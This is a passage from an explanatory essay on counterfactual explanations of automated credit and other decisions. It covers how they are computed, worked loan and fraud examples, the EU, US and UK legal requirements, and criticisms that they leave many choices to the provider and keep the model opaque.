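# The limits of counterfactual explanations: many possible changes, restricted data and models, and a model that stays opaque

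## What a counterfactual explanation is and how one is computed

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in a person's case for an automated decision to come out the other way. In the stock example, a bank's software refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that she would have been approved had her income been €5,000 higher. She learns that her income counted against her and how far it fell short, but nothing else about how the software works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularized the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an explanation that a company could give a layperson without disclosing or simplifying its software. David Martens and Foster Provost had already explained why a program put a document in a given category by finding the words whose removal would change the category, as *Explaining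 Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out.

The bank's software contains a model, a function usually learned from past records that takes in a description of an applicant and returns a score. Each item in the description, such as income or years in the present job, is a feature. The bank approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold, so the model divides all possible applicants into approved and refused, and the line between the two groups is the decision boundary. The original case is the applicant as she applied, a point on the refused side. Any change to her features that moves the point across the boundary is a candidate change. The provider of the explanation (here the bank) reports one of these changes to the recipient (here the applicant).

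### The search for a nearby case

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turn this around: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant. Their search looks for the changed case x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, written as a list of feature values, and x′ is the same list with some values changed. The model's score for x′ is f(x′), and y′ is the score the provider wants it to reach. The first term penalizes missing that target and is zero when f(x′) equals y′. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two cases and penalizes changing too much. The positive number λ (lambda) sets how much weight a miss gets relative to distance.

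Distance needs some care, because a year of employment and a euro of income are not in the same units. Wachter and colleagues add up the changes feature by feature and divide each one by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income in the data. A feature that varies widely between people has a large MAD, so a given change in it adds little distance. A couple of millionaires in the data hardly affect the MAD, which is why the three preferred it to the more usual standard deviation.

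Suppose a bank's records hold five people, with incomes of 20, 24, 34, 44 and 50 thousand euros. The median income is 34, and the incomes differ from it by 14, 10, 0, 10 and 16, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10. The same five people have spent 1, 3, 5, 7 and 12 years in their jobs, which gives a median of 5 and a MAD of 2. The model computes a score as 0.02 × income (in thousands) + 0.05 × years − 0.3, and the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and two years in her job scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the bank refuses her.

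She is 0.1 short. An extra €5,000 would close the gap, at a distance of 5/10 = 0.5. So would two more years in the job, at a distance of 2/2 = 1. Half of each (€2,500 and one year) would also do, at 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. All three are candidate changes, and under this distance the extra income is the nearest. A computer that cannot see this at a glance gets there by raising λ in stages:

| λ | Income in the best changed case | Score |
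|---|---|---|
| 25 | €30,000 | 0.400 |
| 50 | €32,500 | 0.450 |
| 100 | €33,750 | 0.475 |
| 1,000 | €34,875 | 0.4975 |
| 10,000 | about €34,988 | 0.4998 |

At λ = 25, the penalty for missing the target score is so small that the best solution is to change nothing. As λ grows, the solution approaches €35,000 but never reaches it, so the search stops once the score is close enough to the target. A provider that wants the changed case to pass has to aim slightly beyond the threshold or round up.

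With most real models, the search can stop at a low point that is not the lowest, so Wachter and colleagues ran it many times from random values of x′ and kept the best result. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the function, and found the choice of optimiser fairly unimportant. Interpretable Machine Learning's *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, a set of lecture slides, describes the same loop with an optimiser that uses only the model's outputs and not slopes.

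Their demonstration used a small neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) with 941 weights. It predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the law school entrance exam, and the search looked for changes that would bring each of five students to an average prediction. Nothing in the formula restricts race to the two values, 0 and 1, that the dataset uses, and early runs returned races such as 0.3 and −0.4. They therefore ran the search twice, once with race held at each permitted value, and kept the closer answer. With the MAD distance, the first student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. This explanation describes a worse result, because the student's prediction had been above average and y′ can be any output of interest. The third student would have had an average prediction if they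 had scored 33.5 instead of 28 and been white instead of black.

### Judging a changed case

Later work has settled on several measures of a result's quality. The basic one is validity, which means that the changed case actually receives the other decision. Methods do not always achieve this. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods, including the 2017 search, on up to 50 unfavourable decisions per dataset. On a linear model, which adds up weighted features as the bank's does above, the 2017 search gave a valid result every time on both a criminal reoffending dataset and a credit dataset. On a small neural network, it did so for 74% of the reoffending cases and 70% of the credit cases.

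Proximity is how close a counterfactual is to the original case under a chosen distance. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) still measures it with the MAD distance, while Ahmed and colleagues use straight-line distance. In *counterfactuals*, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) divide each numerical change by the feature's full range, count any change of category as 1, and average the results. The choice of distance can affect which change is nearest.

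Sparsity is the number of features changed, and fewer is considered better because people follow short explanations more easily. Adding up absolute changes, as the MAD distance does, tends to favour sparse answers, whereas adding up their squares tends to spread small changes over many features. Sparse answers are not guaranteed, however. In the linear-model tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the 2017 search changed one feature on average in the reoffending data, but nearly eight out of twenty in the credit data.

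Plausibility is how much the changed case resembles real cases. A changed case can lie just across the decision boundary and still be impossible, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. One common measure of plausibility is the average distance from the changed case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Actionability means that the change leaves fixed what a person cannot alter, such as country of birth, and changes other features only in ways the person could achieve. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Alice, who could not act on advice to become ten years younger.

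Verma and colleagues show how these wishes enter the search, by adding terms to the original sum:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X)

The term g penalises the number of features changed, and l penalises distance from the training data X. Actionability restricts which x′ the search may consider. The terms can conflict, because the shortest way across the decision boundary may run through a region with no training data, while a route past real applicants is longer. Dandl and colleagues note that closeness to the original case can also conflict with flipping the decision, because a very close case tends to get a similar score.

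### A statement about the model

An older way to explain a decision is to give each feature a weight showing how much it contributed. A counterfactual explanation gives different information, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues show with two decision rules. In simplified form, the first rule returns yes if either of two features is present, and the second returns yes only if both are. For a case that has both features, the first rule's answer changes to no only if both are removed, while the second's changes if either is removed. Yet Shapley values, a popular kind of weight that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, are one half for each feature under both rules. The weights are correct for what they measure, but a recipient cannot tell from them what would have changed the decision.

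A counterfactual explanation makes a narrow causal claim that changing the input changes the system's output. Anyone with access to the system can check this by entering the new value. The claim does not cover what would happen if the feature changed in the world. Wachter and colleagues use no causal model and treat features as if each could change independently. One of their examples is a network that scores women's risk of diabetes on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that it would have given one woman a score of 0.51 if her insulin reading two hours into the test had been 154.3. This result describes the network's behavior and is no evidence that bringing a woman's insulin to that level would change her chance of getting the disease.

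The gap arises in two places. The first is between what a person does and what happens to her features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider someone who is told that a higher income would get him a loan. If he finds a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero. In the worked example above, the explanation is true of the model, but the applicant who moves to a job at €35,000 scores 0.7 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.4, as before, and the bank refuses her again. If she instead stays in her job for a year and gets a raise of only €2,500, she scores 0.65 + 0.15 − 0.3 = 0.5 and gets the loan.

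The second place is between the features and the outcome the model is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid based on their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening while remaining just as infectious.

### Recourse and contestation

How much this gap matters depends on what the recipient wants to do. Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision in future. Contestation is demanding that someone review or revoke a decision already made, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether they look forward or back. They also distinguish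 both from justifying the use of the model as a whole, which depends on its general reliability and fairness rather than on any one person's case.

The causal gap is a serious problem for recourse because the recipient has to change her actual circumstances, not just the entries on a form. She also needs the model to stay the same until she reapplies, which Verma and colleagues openly assume. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a provider could solve this second problem by contractually promising the better decision to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

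The gap matters much less for contesting a decision. An applicant who learns that the decision depended on her income can check whether the bank has the right figure, and complain if it doesn't. An error in one field of a record can occur without an error in another, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues are content to treat features as independent.

The two uses can also call for different explanations of the same decision. Someone advising the third law student would leave out the words about being white, because she cannot change her race, but she needs those words most if she wants to challenge the prediction. König and colleagues make the general point that an explanation meant for contestation has to be faithful to the model's grounds, whereas advice for recourse has to respect what is possible and what causes what.

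Both uses have three limits, all of which the 2017 paper touches on. Many different changes can flip the same decision, so the one the recipient hears about may look arbitrary. The methods work much better for some kinds of data and model than for others, and images were an early problem. An explanation also shows only some of the ways a decision depends on the features, so the model stays opaque and a harmful combination of features can go unnoticed.

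## The case for explaining a decision without opening the model

A bank whose score is two multiplications and a sum could publish the formula, but few providers use models that simple. Wachter and colleagues were considering neural networks that chain more than a thousand functions and contain more than ten million adjustable numbers, whereas a person can hold about seven items in working memory. They doubted that anyone could give a layperson a meaningful account of such a model's logic, and warned that a law requiring one could rule out many standard methods. So they asked what people need explanations for, and argued that an explanation can meet those needs while the model stays closed.

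### Understanding, contesting and altering

They named three aims a person may have: to understand why the decision went as it did, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better one next time.

Their argument about understanding comes from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that a fact explains a belief if the person would not hold the belief had the fact been different. Suppose a man trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn. "If she had been born in July, he would not trust her" explains his trust, although star signs have no bearing on honesty and nobody has examined his brain. When the explanation is of a model's decision, the model's score takes the place of the belief. The explanation gives the fact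 the score depended on, and it can be true even if that fact is a poor basis for the score.

Counterfactual explanations make decisions easier to contest mainly by reducing the work involved. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues found no duty on companies to disclose which records had influenced a decision. Someone with a large file might therefore have to check tens of thousands of entries. If an explanation cites her income, she can start there. Wachter and colleagues conceded that she might also want to know why the model uses income at all, but she can dispute the figure without knowing that.

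Huang and Grote summarize a later moral defence of the third aim, altering a future decision. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if institutions respond to what they do in regular and understandable ways, and that a refused applicant therefore needs to know how to avoid a second refusal. Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien treat such advice as a set of options, which they say must be achievable and varied enough to suit people with different amounts of time and money.

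Wachter and colleagues also asked for several different explanations per decision. Their search formula returns the nearest changed case, but they thought a diverse set would often be more informative. The bank in the worked example could tell its applicant about both the extra €5,000 and the two extra years in her job. Which explanations to include would depend on what she is able to do, how easily each feature can change, and what law or ethics requires the provider to disclose. They left the rules for making that choice to future work. The defenders already accept that there are many candidate changes, so a critic has to show that something goes wrong in choosing among them.

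### Why feature weights can miss the decision

The main alternative to a counterfactual explanation is a list of feature weights. Two different decision rules can produce identical weights, as in the earlier example of the "either" and "both" rules. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a more damaging example, in which the feature with the largest weight has no effect on the decision.

Their example uses three yes-or-no features, and it is easier to follow with some invented labels. Suppose a bank's fraud software records whether a card purchase was abroad (A), at a casino (C) and at night (N), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It computes the score

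A + C + 10AN + 10CN

and flags any purchase that scores 1 or more. A night-time purchase at a foreign casino scores 1 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 22.

The Shapley values average over the six orders in which the three features can be added. Night adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 10 in the two where it comes second, and 20 in the two where it comes last, so its weight is 10. Abroad adds 1 whenever it comes before night and 11 whenever it comes after, which averages to 6, and casino does the same. By weight, the time of day matters most. Removing features from the purchase gives a different picture:

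| Features removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | Flag |
| Night | 2 | Flag |
| Abroad | 11 | Flag |
| Casino | 11 | Flag |
| Abroad and night | 1 | Flag |
| Casino and night | 1 | Flag |
| Abroad and casino | 0 | No flag |
| All three | 0 | No flag |

Night raises the score a great deal, but only for purchases that the software would flag anyway, so it doesn't change the decision in any row. A cardholder who reads the weights and starts shopping in the daytime will still have her foreign casino purchases flagged.

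Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore explain a decision by a set of features that meets two conditions, which they take from Martens and Provost's 2014 work on classifying documents. Replacing all the features in the set with reference values must change the decision, and replacing only some of them must not. The reference value in this example is 0, but for income it might be the average. Setting all three features to 0 clears the purchase, but setting just abroad and casino to 0 is enough, so that pair is the only explanation that qualifies.

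Someone who prefers weights can reply that they should measure each feature's effect on the decision and not on the score. In this example the repair works: abroad and casino get one half each, and night gets zero. It fails with another of their functions,

A + C − 2AC − AN − CN + 3ACN

When all three features are present, the score is 1 and the software flags the purchase. Removing any one of them lowers the score to 0, so each feature is a complete explanation by itself. But the weights for the decision are again one half, one half and zero. Adding night changes the decision from no to yes in two of the six orders, changes it from yes to no in two others, and has no effect in the remaining two, so its average effect is zero. The cardholder would conclude that the time of day made no difference, although the same purchase at noon would have gone through.

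These functions are contrived, so the three also used real data on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained a model on 70% of the loans to estimate the probability of default, and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose estimate was above 23%. The loan amount had the largest weight in all four refusals they examined. One applicant had asked for $28,000, and her refusal had six explanations. She would have been approved if she had asked for an average amount, $16,122 less, or if she had had an average income and a credit history of average length. The same features had the largest weights in another applicant's refusal, but that refusal had fifteen explanations, and the two sets of explanations had only the loan amount in common.

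For the second applicant, they then allowed changes only to the loan amount and the income, and either change alone was enough. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, she needed both. The weights were one half each in both cases, so she could not have told from them whether she needed one change or both.

This is a strong argument against using weights to answer the question "what would have changed the decision?" As the three acknowledge, weights were not designed to answer that question. The argument gives less support to reporting a single counterfactual explanation, because the advantage in the loan data came from seeing all six explanations, or all fifteen. A provider who picks one of the fifteen avoids the averaging but leaves out fourteen other ways the decision could have changed.

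### What a valid explanation guarantees

Another way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one that imitates it, such as a short list of if-then rules, and explain that instead. The simpler model may disagree with the original, and then the explanation is false. A counterfactual explanation avoids this risk because the provider can run the changed input through the original model and confirm that the decision flips.

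A counterfactual explanation guarantees that this version of the model, given these values and with every other input unchanged, returns the other decision. If the explanation also meets the second of the two conditions above, each feature it names was needed for that particular change. This guarantee does not extend to nearby values. In the bank's formula more income always helps, so €36,000 passes if €35,000 does, but a more complicated model might approve the lower figure and refuse the higher one.

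A counterfactual explanation can be valid even if the feature it names is not a proper basis for the decision. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and job history can act as proxies and make lending unfair when lenders use them to judge applicants, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). "Two more years in your job would have got you the loan" can be true of a model that uses job history as such a proxy.

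### Low cost, secrecy and plain wording

Counterfactual explanations appeal to providers largely because they can be produced with little computation for almost any kind of model, since many search methods need only the model's outputs. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend a search procedure from Martens and Provost. It first tries the features whose replacement lowers the score most, which keeps the search manageable even with thousands of features, such as the words in a document. They used their version on a model with 10,822 features, each recording whether a person had liked a certain Facebook page.

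Their version can also account for what the recipient wants. If a system warns a man about his heart, he cannot act on being told that it would not have warned a woman. By assigning an infinite penalty to changing sex, the provider can search instead for several modest changes in his daily habits.

Wachter and colleagues also point out that a company can give a counterfactual explanation without disclosing other people's data or any detail of its algorithm beyond a few dependencies between inputs and the decision. This answers a common objection from businesses that explaining a model gives away trade secrets or teaches people to game it.

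The remaining advantage of counterfactual explanations is their simple wording. Huang and Grote report the complaint that most explanations of algorithms require a knowledge of statistics that laypeople lack. Counterfactual explanations require much less, and they cite psychological research that children learn to reason this way about the past at some point between the ages of five and twelve. They also think these explanations partly answer critics who say that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions, because a single conditional sentence is not much to ask for. They are nonetheless pessimistic about how much such explanations help people contest a decision.

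### What European law now requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision, and that Article 15 required only a general description of the system. They proposed that companies should offer counterfactual explanations anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where a human had taken part.

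The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), has since read the law more generously. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value she was assigned for each factor.

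The Court held that Article 15 gives her a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and the result it reached in her case. The right is mainly meant to let her contest the decision, a link that Wachter and colleagues had looked for in the text and not found. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and what procedure and principles it applied to them. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either.

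In the passage that matters most for counterfactual explanations, the judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. They did not use the term, but a counterfactual explanation is an obvious way to supply this information. They allowed the national court to accept such information in a case of credit profiling, but did not require it of anyone. A single candidate change may not be enough, since it gives only one point at which the result changes, and "the extent" may require more. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her, and "you would have passed if you were older" would not do that.

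The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must give information it considers a trade secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. Since a company can no longer count on secrecy to avoid explaining a decision, it has more reason to favor an explanation that reveals little.

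### What US lenders must say

American law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it does not require counterfactual explanations. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that telling her she failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

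*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says that the lender must disclose the principal reasons and that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. One accepted way to select reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and to report the factors where she fell furthest behind.

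In the worked example, this method can give a different answer from the nearest counterfactual explanation. The applicant earned 0.60 points for her income of €30,000 and 0.10 for her two years in the job. Suppose that applicants who just pass have an average income of €31,000 and 3.6 years in the job, which gives them 0.62 and 0.18. She is 0.02 behind on income and 0.08 behind on employment, so the notice would list length of employment first. The nearest change under the MAD distance was €5,000 more income. If the lender sent her only that counterfactual, it would tell her how much to change, which the notice does not. But the lender would risk omitting a principal reason, which the interpretation forbids.

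The CFPB had also issued guidance on AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) concerned lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a decision accurately. Another circular (CFPB, 2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately reflect the decision. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, citing the burden of compliance and describing such guidance as generally non-binding (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, and the official interpretation still requires accurate reasons.

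Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A customer with a long file will then not know which entry to check first, which is the problem Wachter and colleagues described.

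## The case that they leave too much to choice and too much hidden

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, the UK's main guidance on this subject, recommends using counterfactual explanations only alongside other methods. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science, published the guidance in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*).

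ICO's *Annexe 3* lists the strengths and limitations of eleven ways to explain a model that people cannot read. It makes three criticisms of counterfactual explanations. First, so many features may matter to a result that a clear explanation is hard to obtain, and the ones the provider selects can seem arbitrary. Second, the methods work only for some types of dataset and function. Third, this kind of explanation "concedes the opacity of the algorithmic model outright", which makes it less able to address harmful feature interactions deep inside the model. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another, as when a night-time purchase raised the fraud score only if it was made abroad or at a casino.

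The wording is almost identical to a passage in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector by Leslie (2019), who worked at the Turing. Leslie praised the method for giving people clear options for getting a better decision, but added the three criticisms to show that it was not a complete solution.

Neither passage gives an example or any evidence. The Lending Club refusals described earlier, one with six explanations and another with fifteen, support the criticism about arbitrary selection. The criticism about datasets and functions is vague, since neither text names the ones that cause trouble. It may also be out of date, since both use the words "as yet". Wachter and colleagues would accept that their method leaves the model opaque, because they designed it to, but they disagree with the critics about whether this is a fault.

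Other methods in the same appendix also have trouble with interactions. According to the ICO, Shapley weights can misstate interactions because the usual calculation assumes that features vary independently. Individual conditional expectation plots, which vary one feature at a time for each case, can detect interactions, and the H-statistic estimates how strong they are. But the H-statistic has no agreed value above which an interaction matters, and it is very slow to calculate on large datasets. The ICO therefore recommends a combination of methods.

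### The guidance after the 2025 Act

After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the ICO put a notice on the guidance saying that it was under review and might change. The ICO has not withdrawn the guidance. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that in October 2026 the ICO still listed it among the existing guidance it was building on. The guidance has never been binding. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2*, which is for technical teams, describes it as good practice and not a statutory code.

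Since 12 May 2026 the regulator has had a duty to write a code with more legal weight on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The law firm expects the code to take effect in 2027, and courts will then have to take it into account where relevant. The code was still forthcoming in mid-November 2026, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

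The best indication of what the code will contain is a March 2026 draft, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which the regulator says will inform it. The chapter on safeguards, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), would require a provider to explain which aspects of a person's case influenced a fully automated decision. The provider would also have to understand either the underlying rules or the factors that influenced the decision well enough to explain them. A counterfactual explanation identifies some of those factors. A bank that knew nothing else about its model could hardly claim to understand the rules, but knowing those factors may be enough.

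### What useful advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues make a more detailed case against relying on these explanations. They identify four assumptions that must hold for an explanation that mentions only a few features to help the person who receives it, and find that providers seldom defend them.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. This can fail because changing one feature may change another, as in the earlier example of the applicant who changes jobs for a higher income and loses her length of employment. It can also fail because of timing. Suppose an applicant could get a loan with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he may as well wait. If he needs the money now and has a better-paid job on offer, only the higher income is useful to him. A model that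 represents income and months of employment as two numbers cannot distinguish these situations.

Another assumption is that the training data can show how much of one feature is equivalent to a given amount of another. In the bank example, the extra €5,000 was nearer than two more years in the job. Suppose a second bank uses the same scoring formula, but its customers' incomes vary less and their time in the job varies more, with MADs of €4,000 and four years. The extra income is then at a distance of 5/4 = 1.25 and the extra years at 2/4 = 0.5, so the second bank would tell the same applicant that she needed two more years in her job. The advice differs only because the two banks have different customers in their data.

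Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure distance by the money, time or effort a person would need to make a change. But this varies from person to person, and a provider that has to find it out can no longer produce explanations automatically.

A more serious risk is that searching for the easiest change favours features people can alter, and so may conceal that a decision depended largely on one they cannot, such as race. Suppose the bank's formula took 0.1 off the score of everyone in a certain ethnic group. A member of that group with an income of €37,000 and two years in her job would score 0.74 + 0.10 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.44, and the bank would refuse her. It could truthfully tell her that €3,000 more income would have got her the loan. But an applicant from outside the group with the same income and job would have scored 0.54 and passed. If the search is limited to features she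 can change, no explanation will mention her ethnicity, and she may believe she was refused because of something under her control.

Providers also assume that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. Someone considering a job with better health insurance would be foolish to turn it down because a lender told him to stay longer in his current one. A higher income improves much more than a person's access to credit, so it may be worth pursuing even when a smaller change would be enough to get the loan.

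The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Lenders routinely retrain their models, and if many borrowers follow the same advice, their behaviour can change the data and prompt a retraining. Monotonic means that moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the result worse. A model might instead classify people with two to four years in a job as good risks and people with five or more as bad ones. An applicant with one year in her job who is told she needs one more, but waits four before reapplying, could then be rejected because she waited too long. Lenders also set interest rates, so there are more than two possible outcomes. A borrower who would accept only a cheap loan learns nothing useful from hearing how to qualify for an expensive one, and may not realise that a cheaper one exists.

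Some of these assumptions are more damaging than others. A provider can impose monotonicity when it trains the model, and the bank's formula already has it. A contractual promise of the kind Wachter and colleagues suggested would deal with retraining. The assumptions about what a person can do, how hard each change would be and what other goals she has are harder to guarantee, because they depend on facts about her life that are not in the provider's data.

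### The provider's power to choose

Providers could try to collect those facts. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the provider has to intrude on a person's ability to run her own life in order to respect it. A lender that knew about an applicant's health, new baby or plans to return to college could give her better advice. But people share such things with friends and doctors expecting them to go no further. If lenders could see applicants' social media, people might start to choose or hide their friends for the sake of their credit.

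The three concede that giving up private information can sometimes leave a person more in control. A client tells her lawyer a great deal and may not follow the advice she gets back, yet few people would say she loses her autonomy by hiring a lawyer. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, while a lender has no such duty to an applicant.

This matters because the provider has many choices to make. Neither the law nor the technical proposals settle which features an explanation may include, how difficult each change is, or how features depend on one another. A lender explaining how to qualify for a loan must also choose which interest rate the explanation should aim for. It could ask the applicant, pick the rate it thinks is right for her, or pick the rate that earns it the most. An explanation based on the most profitable rate would still be valid, because the changed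 case would be approved, so validity doesn't protect the applicant from a self-interested choice. Barocas and colleagues do not show that lenders behave this way, but lenders have a clear incentive to do so.

They propose requiring providers to at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and they think it is worth exploring a duty to act in the recipient's interest, like the one lawyers owe clients. They also want research on what people do after receiving an explanation, including records of how earlier applicants in similar circumstances eventually succeeded.

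A simpler remedy would be to give the applicant more options and let her choose. Several researchers have proposed a varied set of explanations, and some firms already offer interactive tools, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator. The difficulty is that each additional answer reveals more of the model. With a model as small as the bank's, two are enough. Suppose the applicant, who has €30,000 and two years, learns that either €35,000 and two years or €30,000 and four years would have passed. If she knows that the model just adds up weighted amounts of these two features, she can draw a straight line through the two points and recover the whole rule:

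income (in thousands) + 2.5 × years ≥ 40

Copying a larger model would take many more answers, but making explanations more useful would still threaten the secrecy that attracted firms to them. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms worried about copying or gaming will let applicants explore freely.

### Models that people can read

Once she has recovered the rule, the applicant is much better off than she was with either explanation. She can see that if she changes jobs and her length of employment drops to zero, the new job has to pay €40,000, not €35,000. She can also work out which combinations of a raise and a wait would be enough. Some critics conclude that organisations should use models that people can read directly from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, urged this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), and Boris Babic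 and Glenn Cohen (2023) also consider explanations added afterwards a poor substitute for such models.

According to Leslie, a readable model's output should change at a constant rate, and always in the same direction, as an input changes. The model should also have few enough features and interactions for a person to understand what each part does. For example, a job applicant with a higher exam score should never lose out to an otherwise identical one with a lower score, and a reader can confirm this from the model itself without testing individual cases. A model need not meet all these conditions perfectly to be useful. Leslie also counts decision trees, lists of if-then rules and extensions of linear regression as readable, and says that they often perform very well on well-structured data when the designers know the field. He advises public bodies to consider them first, particularly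 where decisions are sensitive or safety-critical.

Leslie warns that explanations added afterwards can be wrong about some cases if they rely on a simplified copy of the model. Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem, but they still leave a lot out. If the bank published its formula, anyone could see the deduction for an ethnic group, whereas a thousand truthful letters about income might never mention it. Even with the formula, a reader would need outside knowledge to recognise length of employment as a proxy for something the lender is not allowed to use.

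Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply that a readable model is not always available. Leslie himself says that the most effective models for classifying images, recognising speech or finding anomalies in video are likely to be opaque. He would allow a public body to use an opaque model after weighing the risks, if additional tools can explain the results well enough for the setting. Counterfactual explanations are among the tools he lists.

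A readable model does not help the applicant if the provider keeps it secret. If a bank treats its formula as a trade secret, she understands its decision no better than she would if the bank used a neural network.

Disclosing the full model may not help her either. Real credit models can have many features, and Barocas and colleagues accept that someone who sees the complete model may find it overwhelming and prefer a counterfactual explanation, even if she has to reveal more about herself to get a suitable one. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

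These replies justify giving applicants something shorter than the model. They are a much weaker defence of using an opaque model where a readable one would do as well, because the bank's staff and its regulator also need to know what the model does, and they have the time and training to read a model. A bank could score applicants with a formula that its auditors can read and still tell the refused applicant about the extra €5,000.

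## Why many different changes flip the same decision

An extra €5,000 of income would have got the bank's applicant her loan, but so would many other changes. She has an income of €30,000 and two years in her job, and the bank approves anyone whose income (in thousands) plus 2.5 times their years in the job comes to at least 40. On a graph of income against years, the combinations that total exactly 40 form a straight line. Any point on or beyond that line would get her the loan, so there are infinitely many possible changes. Most are larger than necessary, such as moving to an income of €50,000 and nine years in the job. If we leave those out and count time in whole months, 25 remain, ranging from a €5,000 raise with no wait to a 24-month wait with no raise. Each extra month of waiting reduces the raise she needs by about €208, so none of the 25 has both a shorter wait and a smaller raise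 than another.

With three features the decision boundary is a surface, and with twenty it has nineteen dimensions, so a search can cross it in many more directions. A curved boundary can also come close to the applicant in several places, each of which may lead to entirely different advice.

### Counting sets of yes/no changes

When features have only two values, we can count the candidates exactly. Suppose a lender checks five conditions, such as having a guarantor or a savings account, and approves anyone who meets at least three. An applicant who meets none can choose which three to meet in 10 ways. All ten change the same number of features, and none includes an unnecessary change. If the lender requires five conditions out of ten, there are 252 ways, and if it requires ten out of twenty, there are 184,756.

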